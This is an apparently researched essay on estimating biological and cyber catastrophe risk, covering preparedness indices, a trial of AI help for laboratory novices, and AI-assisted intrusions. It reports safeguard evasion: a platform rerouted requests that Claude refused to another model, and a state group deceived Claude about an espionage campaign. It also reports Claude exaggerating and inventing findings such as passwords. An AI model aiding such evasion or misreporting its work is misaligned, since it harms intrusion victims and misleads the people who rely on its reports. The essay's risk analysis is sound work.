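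Several of the people behind the index replied that April that it measured what a country was able to do, and couldn't predict whether its leaders would do it. They had also warned in 2019 that no country was fully prepared, and had placed the United States near the bottom for access to healthcare. This is a fair defence of the index, but it means that a high score doesn't predict how well a country will perform.

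Early studies found that the index poorly predicted how countries fared against COVID-19. Najmul Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between countries' scores and how quickly they detected the disease, or between scores and death rates. Other studies found that countries with higher scores had reported more deaths. This is probably partly an artefact, since rich countries tend to score well, have older populations and record more of their deaths. But in a 2022 study in *The Lancet*, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators adjusted for many such differences across 177 countries and still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections or fatality rates. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections.

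Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023), who included some of the index's developers, gave a stronger reply. They used estimates of excess deaths instead of reported deaths and adjusted for age. They found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality, but only with one of the three sets of estimates they tried. The index may therefore have some predictive value on average across countries, but the evidence is weak, and the index was badly misleading about the country it ranked first.

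The index mostly recorded whether a country had the right plans, laws and facilities. It therefore overrated US biodefence, just as assessments based on similar evidence had overrated Iraq's ability to attack.

### The vaccines

The same government had one of its greatest public health successes that year. Moderna and government scientists settled on a vaccine design within days of seeing the virus's genome, and a volunteer received the first dose on 16 March. On 11 December, eleven months after the genome was released, the FDA authorised a vaccine from Pfizer and the German company BioNTech. The previous record, set by the mumps vaccine in the 1960s, was about four years. An analyst who judged American competence by the test kits would have been far too pessimistic about vaccines.

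The vaccine developers had advantages that the CDC's small laboratory lacked, including years of research on related viruses. The government also backed six vaccines at once and ordered doses before anyone knew which would work, whereas the FDA's rules had left the country relying on a single test. Three of the six vaccines had reached the American public by the end of 2021, which was enough. If each of six candidates has an independent 40% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%.

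### How prompt detection lowers a risk estimate

Even this response came late for many people. Nearly 300,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the time the FDA authorised the first vaccine.

In the formula of Anterola and colleagues, a slow defender mostly raises h, the harm from a successful attack. Suppose a prompt response to an outbreak would limit deaths to 1,000, while a late one would allow 100,000. An analyst who assumes a prompt response puts h at 1,000. With a 10% chance of a late response, the expected number of deaths is 10,900, and with a 50% chance it is 50,500. Raising the chance of a late response from zero to 10% therefore multiplies the estimate by about eleven, while raising it from 10% to 50% multiplies it by less than five.

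Delay does the most harm when a disease is contagious. If infections go undetected for three weeks, they grow 128-fold if they double every three days and eightfold if they double every week. The slow diagnosis in 2001 did much less damage than a similar delay would with a contagious disease, because anthrax doesn't spread between people. Nobody knows how many lives a working test would have saved in February 2020, since testing helps only if people act on the results.

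Righetti's estimate of deaths per epidemic avoids this problem because it comes mainly from natural pandemics and already reflects how real governments have performed. The error is more likely when an analyst lists the safeguards one by one and assumes that each will work as designed. Past delays are a better starting point. The US took just over two weeks to recognise the first anthrax letters, 23 days to replace the COVID-19 test kits, and more than ten years to discover that Dugway was shipping live anthrax.

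## Novices in the laboratory with AI assistance

When Righetti built his model, he had only surveys and comparisons for estimating how often a novice could build a virus. He then helped run a trial that measured something close to that rate. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which Active Site, a research non-profit in Massachusetts, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory and let half of them use AI.

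By early 2025, AI systems were outscoring biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It was unclear whether this ability would help a beginner do laboratory work. Studies by RAND and OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 had tested planning on paper. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a chatbot, and OpenAI found that GPT-4 raised people's scores by less than one point out of ten. The few studies of practical laboratory work had been very small or very short.

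### The trial

Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences, so most roughly fit OpenAI's definition of a novice. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before Active Site randomly split them into two groups. The internet group (76 people) could search the web but couldn't use AI tools. The AI group (77 people) could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

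The five tasks were handling tiny volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Hong and colleagues treat growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus as the core tasks, because anyone making a virus from scratch would need all three. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

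The success rates for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, and the other figures come from Hong and colleagues. A ratio above 1 means better results with AI.

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
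| Producing a virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all the core tasks. Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of the differences is statistically significant.

The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks.

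The study is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The AI group did 1.4 percentage points worse on the core tasks, with an interval from 9.9 points worse to 6.9 points better. Righetti's main AI scenario starts from a trial in which AI adds ten points, so the models of mid-2025 probably fell short of that scenario, at least on tasks like these.

AI did seem to help a little along the way. The AI group finished growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

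People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may teach manual skills better than text. Participants who used AI more were not significantly better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping, while the internet group became more confident that AI would have helped them.

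### What the successes say about skill

Some of Righetti's reviewers argued that people who pass one step of an attack are better than average at the next. The trial provides some rare data on this. Active Site let participants try to produce the virus only after they had succeeded at growing cells, so anyone who produced the virus and assembled the DNA had completed all the core tasks. Nine of the 153 participants did both, whereas the success rates in the table imply that about four would have if the two tasks required unrelated talents.

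An analyst who multiplied the two rates would therefore have underestimated the number of successes by more than half. Dropouts explain little of this gap, because the same calculation for the 128 people who attended nearly every session still gives only between four and five successes. Nine people is a small sample, but the result fits the view that a few able and persistent people account for most of the danger.

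In other ways, the trial was easier than a real attack. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants didn't have to buy equipment without attracting attention. It also paid them to attend, and 84% came to at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti's persistence curve, by contrast, implies that half of all would-be attackers give up within two months. The tasks were separate and partly simplified, and the virus is easier to build than influenza. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and study at night, and the trial's rules allowed neither.

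### Bad plans and clumsy hands

Novices might fail because they lack manual skill or because they start with a bad plan. To distinguish between these causes, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes their findings on the DNA task. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them. They could do this part entirely on a computer, so a good AI system should have been especially useful.

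In the AI group, 60 of the 77 people requested materials. Their notebooks showed what each person had used in their last attempt, and 31 of the 60 had a plan that could not have worked. Of those 31, 27 had used the wrong pieces of DNA and four had tried to join the right pieces in the wrong way. Of the 29 people whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. The original analysis made most of the failures seem to have happened at the bench because it counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested other pieces of DNA as well.

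Many of the novices' bad plans followed bad advice from the models. Hong and colleagues had noted that the models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 avoid several of the serious errors that the trial's models made. The older models were also much worse at handling poorly written questions, which novices tend to ask. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, even if the novices' practical skills were no better.

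The 41% is probably too high as a measure of novices' practical skill. The people who worked out a correct plan may have been cleverer or more careful than the rest, and so better at the bench too. The counting method may also inflate the figure, because someone who started with a correct plan, failed at the bench and then switched to a wrong plan counts only as a planning failure. The sample is also small, with 12 successes among 29 people, so a standard 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%.

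The same numbers give a rough idea of what better advice could have achieved. Suppose an AI system had given all 60 people a correct plan. If the 31 who planned badly had all still failed at the bench, 20% of the 60 would have succeeded. If they had succeeded at the same rate as the other 29, 41% would have. The true figure is presumably between the two.

Good advice on DNA would not have been enough for most people to complete the whole sequence, though, because only 14 people in the AI group produced the virus. Four of them had also assembled the DNA, which completed the core tasks. Unless AI also got better at helping with the virus, perfect help with the DNA could have raised that number to at most 14, or 18% of the group. That upper limit is almost 12 percentage points above the internet group's rate, slightly more than the gain in Righetti's scenario, but reaching it would require all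 14 to succeed with the DNA, which is unlikely.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people without basic knowledge of a subject can't tell good AI advice from bad. In the DNA task, for example, 31 people acted on plans that an experienced biologist would probably have rejected.

How much this matters depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a novice follows AI advice on ten decisions in a project without being able to check it. If the advice is right 90% of the time, the chance of getting all ten right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99%, the chance is about 90%. This part of her argument therefore gets weaker as models improve, even if novices never learn to judge the advice.

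She also argues that even correct instructions don't give anyone laboratory skills or a team's communal knowledge, and that users have to adapt the instructions to local conditions, as the staff at Stepnogorsk discovered. She stresses that producing an agent in quantity, keeping it stable and spreading it take different skills, and that somebody has to make the stages fit together. She thinks most assessments of AI cover only the first stage, designing the agent, and so exaggerate the threat.

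SecureBio's scientists think that people use the term "tacit knowledge" too loosely. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Running a whole protocol and recognising common failures each take weeks to months. Learning to adapt a protocol to new conditions or to diagnose an undocumented failure can take years. They accept that this last kind of judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that an attacker may not need it, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

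On basic skills, the trial mostly supports SecureBio. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks without a teacher, a skill biologists have traditionally learned from a mentor. Hong and colleagues call the result much higher than anticipated, which is odd because they had assumed 53% when planning the trial. But only 12% of the internet group produced the virus, and even fewer completed the core tasks, so "weeks" seems a better estimate for one technique than for a series.

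Jia and colleagues also point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer living things. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. It is weaker evidence that an attacker working alone could learn it, because most students have teachers and can ask for help.

Much of the disagreement seems to arise because the two sides have different weapons in mind. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studies programmes meant to produce large stocks for military use. Her two main examples, the Soviet anthrax and smallpox weapons, both involved moving production to a new site. SecureBio's researchers are more worried about someone recreating a virus from its genetic material. If that virus spreads from person to person, the attacker doesn't need a factory or the team to run it, and most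 of the later stages she describes matter much less. Her account fits better for anthrax or a toxin, which don't spread between people, and Aum Shinrikyo's failures are a better guide there.

The main uncertainty is therefore whether someone with only basic skills could make a contagious virus that would start an epidemic. The trial can't settle this, because it used a harmless virus that can't spread. Righetti assumed that even a contagious virus would cause an epidemic in only one release in five. Expert judgement may also matter more here than SecureBio allows, since a novice could follow every step and still not know whether the result was dangerous.

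### Newer models

The 2026 evidence on newer models comes largely from computer-based tests. The best models are still unreliable at the kind of judgement that Jia and colleagues put at the difficult end of their scale. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 decisions from real laboratory records, asking them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next experiment.

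A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the models had the relevant knowledge. An expert could supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't, so the same model may be much more useful to the expert. However, these tasks came from drug discovery and genomics, where the right answer is often new, and following a known method should be easier.

Novices can also gain a lot from AI and still perform badly. *Novice Uplift?* discusses a trial in which people answered biology questions on a computer. AI raised their accuracy from 5% to 17%, but they still got about five in six questions wrong. Laboratory work may be harder to test this way because real results are messy and ambiguous. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine tasks in November 2026. It says that older tests used images selected for scientific papers and may miss this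 ambiguity.

If a new laboratory trial did find a large gain, the risk would probably rise by a smaller factor. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

Righetti's inputs produce nearly the same result. If everyone without a biology PhD became five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and nothing else changed, the annual chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 0.30%. The increase is this small because people with biology PhDs account for most of the baseline risk.

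### Five cases involving trained scientists

Trials of novices provide little evidence about how much AI helps those PhDs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use AI agents to test far more biological designs than before. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases, all involving working scientists, in which people used Claude models for biology that could support weapons development.

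The first case began with a grant application for research at a military institute on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request would normally have gone through a platform that served dozens of scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic's filter blocked it, but the platform's developers had arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude refused. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, and the operator returned within days.

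In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest models, and the company judged that most of the help was clerical. In the third case, a customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 for about an hour to draft an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox, and the filter didn't stop it.

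The last two cases involved toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, for the stated purpose of finding new medicines. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The filter let most of this work through. Anthropic writes that this was "by design", because it had built the filter to keep novices from developing known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

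The scientists may not have been attackers. Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm, and *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz warning against treating the cases as evidence of a secret weapons programme. Researchers might disguise their location to hide something, or just to get the best tools for their careers. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

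Five cases that Anthropic chose to publish can't show that experts misuse AI more often than novices, because a novice who asks a blunt question and gets blocked leaves investigators little to write about. Anthropic notes that users who openly state a wish to cause harm are often unsophisticated.

A novice who asks how to make a known weapon has no ordinary reason for asking, so a filter can block the request without obstructing much legitimate science. But an expert's request may look just like the daily work of a laboratory that develops vaccines or painkillers. A company that tests its filters only against novices could therefore overestimate how well they work.

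Novice thresholds can still be useful. OpenAI and Anthropic both have further thresholds for more capable attackers, and safeguards aimed at novices made sense while models were too weak to help anyone else. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It does not give that assurance for its current models, and it has put wider restrictions on biology questions in Claude Fable 5.

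Righetti's inputs suggest that help for experts deserves at least as much attention as help for novices. Doubling the PhDs' laboratory success rate from 20% to 40% would raise the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 0.27%. A fivefold improvement among everyone without a PhD would raise it only slightly more. Active Site has suggested extending its method to PhD students, which would help show whether such a doubling is realistic.

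Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. Vetting should exclude most novices and hinder resellers. It would be less effective against insiders. Bruce Ivins, who had spent two decades researching vaccines at an Army laboratory, would almost certainly have qualified.

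## WannaCry and NotPetya: state cyberattacks that went wrong

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, lost some of its hacking tools even though the people who do this work need security clearances. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the tools online. In April 2017 it released a set for breaking into Windows computers, including one called EternalBlue. Within eleven weeks, North Korea and Russia had each used EternalBlue in an attack that spread around the world, and much of the damage brought the attackers no obvious benefit.

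### The leak and the patch

Reuters' *Probe of Leaked U.S. NSA Hacking Tools Examines Operative's 'Mistake'* (2016) reports that investigators suspected an NSA employee or contractor had carelessly left the first batch of leaked tools on a remote computer about three years earlier, and that Russian hackers had found them there. The person soon admitted the error, but the NSA didn't warn the companies whose products were at risk. It watched for anyone else using the tools, and because it saw nobody, it felt no obligation to tell the companies.

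Not seeing anyone else use the NSA's exploit was weak evidence that nobody else had it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of other NSA tools since March 2016, perhaps after copying them from an NSA attack.

Nobody has publicly confirmed how EternalBlue itself got out. Schneier (2017), in *Who Are the Shadow Brokers?*, thought it very unlikely that someone at the NSA had connected the wrong server to an outside network, because that would be a rookie mistake. He may be right, but the investigators' theory about the first batch involved a similar mistake.

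IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* reports that the NSA had used EternalBlue for five years. According to a Washington Post story quoted in Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017), some officials had discussed whether the underlying flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. They told the company only when a leak looked unavoidable. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on 14 March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool.

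Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison is fair to the NSA, but it leaves out that defenders, unlike the targets of a missile, could protect themselves with a software update. The March patch blocked EternalBlue itself, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

### WannaCry in British hospitals

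WannaCry began spreading on 12 May 2017. It was ransomware, which locks a computer's files and demands money to unlock them, and also a worm, which copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts that run hospitals and other services in England, although the attackers hadn't singled out the NHS. It infected 34 of them, locking staff out of their devices. The other 46 avoided infection but lost services, for example because they had shut down their email as a precaution or shared systems with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 GP practices, and five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

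NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated about 19,500 in total, based on the usual ratio of follow-up appointments to first ones. At least 139 patients lost an urgent appointment for suspected cancer. Trusts reported no harm to patients, though nobody had counted the diverted ambulances or the cancelled GP appointments. The Department of Health later put the cost at £92 million, mostly for IT work, while a 2019 study by Saira Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million.

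Hospitals had eight weeks to install the patch before the attack. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent alerts about it on 17 March and 28 April. Most of the infected devices ran a version of Windows that the patch would have protected. Some equipment was harder to patch, because scanners often ran an old version of Windows that only the manufacturer could update. The trusts could still have disconnected those machines from the network.

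The Department of Health didn't know whether trusts had acted on the alerts, because it had no formal way of checking. NHS Digital had assessed security at 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it couldn't force them to fix anything. The department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack but had never tested it locally. On the day of the attack, some trusts called the police and others called national bodies, and staff shared information on WhatsApp because email was down.

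General ratings of management would have done little to identify the vulnerable trusts. Inspectors had rated leadership "inadequate" at four of the 34 infected trusts (12%), compared with 7% of uninfected organisations. If the infected trusts had matched that 7%, two or three of them would have had the rating. The inspectors hadn't looked at how well leaders managed computer security, so their ratings had much the same weakness as the index that ranked the United States first for biodefence.

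### A ransom not worth paying

The WannaCry attackers demanded $300 in bitcoin for each computer, but paying didn't unlock it. The ransom note sent all victims to the same three bitcoin addresses, which made it hard to tell who had paid. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, said at the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017) that people stopped paying once they heard it didn't work. Bossert didn't know how much the attack had raised, but bitcoin payments are public. Journalists watching the three addresses saw someone empty them in August 2017, when they held about $140,000, or roughly 70 cents for each infected computer.

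The attack ended almost by accident. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry's code contained an unregistered web address. BuzzFeed News' *Words Of Praise But No Forgiveness For Hacker* recounts that he registered the address out of curiosity, which stopped WannaCry from spreading. Of the 34 NHS trusts that had already lost access to devices, 29 were in two regions that NHS England believes WannaCry reached early in the day.

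Some evidence suggests that WannaCry was a botched attempt at crime. Bossert thought instead that the attackers had wanted havoc and saw the money as a side benefit, which would explain the useless ransom system. But Symantec found that the same attackers had used earlier versions, without EternalBlue, in a few small attacks between February and April 2017. Someone who wanted maximum havoc also had no reason to include an off switch that a stranger could use. And Bossert himself said that Russia and China had suffered badly, although North Korea depends heavily on China.

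The attackers weren't generally bad at stealing money. In 2018 US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over both WannaCry and the 2016 theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank. Most likely, a group skilled at careful, targeted theft added a powerful stolen tool to an unfinished product and lost control of it.

### How NotPetya left Ukraine

On 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, a second worm crippled banks, newspapers and electricity companies in Ukraine. Researchers named it NotPetya because it imitated older ransomware called Petya. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over the attack (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States of America v. Yuriy Sergeyevich Andrienko*, 2020). No court has tested the charges.

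Prosecutors allege that the officers hid NotPetya in updates to a popular Ukrainian accounting program, which companies used to send tax information to the government. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used it too. Their Ukrainian computers were often on the same network as their computers elsewhere, so NotPetya could spread from a Ukrainian office to the rest of the company.

By the prosecutors' timeline, the attack began at 12:14 pm Moscow time, and two hours and nine minutes later NotPetya had infected a computer at Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, through a connection to another infected organisation. The hospitals lost important systems, including those for cardiology and radiology, for about a week. The attackers kept sending out NotPetya for more than an hour after it reached Pennsylvania. NotPetya also spread to companies in Russia, including the state oil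 company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz.

Installing the March patch wasn't enough to stop NotPetya, because it also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to get into patched ones. A company that had patched 99% of its 500 computers would still have five unpatched, and an infection on any of them could spread to the rest. A threat model that counted this company as 99% protected would be badly wrong.

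NotPetya also demanded $300 in bitcoin, but the attackers had no means of unlocking the files. This was probably a failure in WannaCry's case, but NotPetya's attackers planned it that way and used the ransom note to disguise an attack meant to destroy data.

### What the damage figures cover

Estimates of NotPetya's cost differ by a factor of ten, mostly because they cover different victims. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) collected the losses that large listed companies had reported, then estimated how much those companies' customers had lost. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* gives the widely repeated worldwide figure of "as much as $10 billion", which comes from a White House assessment that Bossert confirmed to *Wired* in 2018.

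| Estimate | Whose losses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $1 billion | FedEx, a drug company and Heritage Valley | The victims' costs, according to prosecutors |
| $1.8 billion | Eight large listed companies | Company filings and news reports |
| $7.3 billion | Customers of those companies | A statistical estimate of lost profits |
| Up to $10 billion | Everyone | No published method |

The customers' losses are the least certain of the three figures with a known basis. *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers* (Roland, 2020) reported the estimate from the first version of the study, which a revision halved a year later. Even a single company's loss is hard to determine. The $1.8 billion total includes $670 million for the drug maker Merck in 2017, but Merck later put its losses at about $1.4 billion in a lawsuit against its insurers.

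The second and third rows add up to $9.1 billion, but this doesn't confirm the White House figure, because Crosignani and colleagues left out Ukrainian and Russian firms, hospitals and government agencies. Ukraine's losses are especially hard to estimate. The security company ESET put 80% of the damage there, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018), but ESET seems to have counted infections that its software detected rather than financial losses.

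### Did Russia mean it to spread?

Crosignani and colleagues describe NotPetya as spreading "inadvertently" beyond its target. The harm it did in Russia is some evidence for this, since an attacker who foresaw the damage would presumably have tried to protect Rosneft.

But prosecutors allege that the officers designed NotPetya to spread to connected networks and acted "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties". For more than two months beforehand, the attackers had been collecting the official identification numbers of companies that used the accounting program, so they could have found out which companies they were about to hit. They also celebrated after the attack. Craig Williams, a researcher at the technology company Cisco, told *Wired* that it was wishful thinking to call the spread an accident. He saw it as a warning to foreign companies not to do business in Ukraine.

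The attackers probably knew that NotPetya would spread beyond Ukraine, didn't much care, and misjudged how far it would go. Indifference, a matter of intent, and misjudgement, a failure of competence, lead to different forecasts. An attacker who made a mistake may correct it next time, but an indifferent one will limit the damage only if it harms their own interests. In 2022 Microsoft reported that, after invading Ukraine, Russia had been careful to confine its destructive software to particular networks inside the country. Russia had either learned how to limit the damage or found a reason to limit it.

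### Stuxnet, the careful worm

Years earlier, the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet, a much more selective worm. It sabotaged the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz, while feeding operators false data so that everything looked normal. Zetter, in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, dates its first use to 2007. Stuxnet's developers wrote it to interfere only with equipment arranged like the machinery at Natanz, and gave it a date after which it would stop spreading. The *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested it on centrifuges of the same type.

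Stuxnet still spread far beyond Natanz. By late September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. The American oil company Chevron found Stuxnet on its network but reported no damage. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported that US officials blamed a programming error that let the worm leave Natanz on an engineer's laptop. But in 2014 the security company Kaspersky traced the infections back to five Iranian companies outside the plant, which suggests that Stuxnet was already spreading before it reached Natanz. Either way, the spread helped outsiders discover a secret operation, but its developers' precautions kept the physical damage almost entirely at Natanz.

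It is less clear that Stuxnet achieved its goal. David Albright and colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security estimated from international inspectors' reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, around a tenth of those at Natanz. Iran's centrifuges were unreliable and it normally replaced up to a tenth of them in a year, but losing that many within a few months was unusual. Sanger's sources in the US government believed that the wider sabotage campaign had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years.

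Ivanka Barzashka, then a researcher at King's College London, argued in 2013 that Stuxnet had delayed Iran's nuclear programme only slightly, because production of enriched uranium had continued to grow. She even thought the attack might have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses in the programme. The dispute is largely over how fast production would have grown without Stuxnet, which nobody can observe. Still, the growth in output makes a delay of two years hard to believe, and a delay of some months fits the evidence better.

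### Two kinds of competence

Skill at reaching a goal is separate from skill at limiting damage. The attackers behind NotPetya crippled Ukrainian networks but didn't contain the effects. The attackers behind Stuxnet contained its physical effects well, though they may have delayed Iran's nuclear program by only months. A threat model that gives each attacker a single skill level will miss those who can reach their goal but can't, or won't, limit the damage.

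WannaCry is a good test of such a model. An analyst who judged the attackers by their ransom system would have called them amateurs and expected little harm, while one who judged them by EternalBlue would have put them near the top of RAND's scale and expected a profitable, controlled operation. Zhang's six attributes would not have helped much either, because none covers the ability to limit damage.

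In Anterola and colleagues' formula, skill at reaching a goal raises P, the chance of success, and skill at limiting damage lowers h, the harm that follows. More competence can therefore increase or reduce the expected harm. Tools that are stolen or built with AI may raise P without giving the attacker any of the knowledge needed to lower h. Limiting Stuxnet's damage required detailed knowledge of the target and probably a lot of testing, and an attacker in a hurry can skip both.

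One objection to generalizing from WannaCry and NotPetya is that both are extreme cases. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists several hundred publicly known state cyber operations since 2005. Most were espionage, and very few spread out of control. The GRU unit accused of launching NotPetya had also attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. The first attack cut off more than 225,000 customers and the second cut power in Kyiv for about an hour, but prosecutors describe no wider spread from either. Contained operations are also less likely to become public, so the true share of disasters is probably smaller than the known cases suggest.

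This is a good reason not to assume that a typical state operation will escape. But rare disasters can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose a contained operation does $10 million of damage and an uncontrolled one does $10 billion. If two operations in 500 escape, those two cause about 80% of the total damage. If one in 1,000 escapes, it causes about half. Two cases are far too few to estimate the real escape rate.

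The power-grid attacks stayed contained partly because the attackers broke into chosen companies and remotely operated much of the equipment themselves. A worm spreads between networks on its own, so attackers have to build in any limits before they release it. The share of attackers who use worms may therefore matter more to the estimate than the average attacker's skill.

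## Criminals and states using AI for computer intrusions

The attackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya got a powerful tool from a leak, but they still had to run the operations themselves. By 2025, some attackers were handing much of that work to AI systems. The best accounts come from technology companies, especially Anthropic, whose staff can examine what its Claude models did for an attacker. They are detailed but cover only attackers the companies caught and chose to write about.

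### Three operations from 2025 and early 2026

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a lone criminal who used Claude to steal data and threaten to publish it. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude looked for ways into networks, collected passwords, sorted the stolen data and worked out from the victims' finances how much to demand. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and were occasionally higher. Anthropic lists no payments, so the criminal may have earned much less.

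The criminal was probably not a novice, because they had given Claude written guidance on which techniques to prefer. The same report has a clearer example of AI replacing skill. North Koreans who had fraudulently obtained remote jobs at technology companies seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude.

A Chinese state-sponsored group was much better organised. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into "a handful" of them. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

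That percentage measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much skill the operation needed. People had built the system that divided the attack among several copies of Claude, and had deceived Claude about what the work was for. They also had to check its results, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. An operator who couldn't recognise false results would have been misled by them, much as the novices were by bad advice about DNA.

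The least skilled of the three attackers reached the most machines. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking individual or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in January and February 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rated the attacker's technical ability as low to medium and found that at least two commercial AI services had supplied tools and attack plans. The attacker got in through weak passwords on devices that didn't require a second proof of identity.

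This attacker mostly failed at anything harder. When a target had installed its updates or closed unnecessary connections, the AI's plan stopped working, and the attacker couldn't repair or replace it and moved on to another target. The attacker also left plans, passwords and victims' data unencrypted on a publicly accessible server, which is how Amazon learned so much. The 600 firewalls belonged to fewer than 600 organisations, since some owned several. Amazon doesn't report the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

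### Five operations disclosed in September 2026

Anthropic described five more intrusion campaigns in the report that also covered the biology cases.

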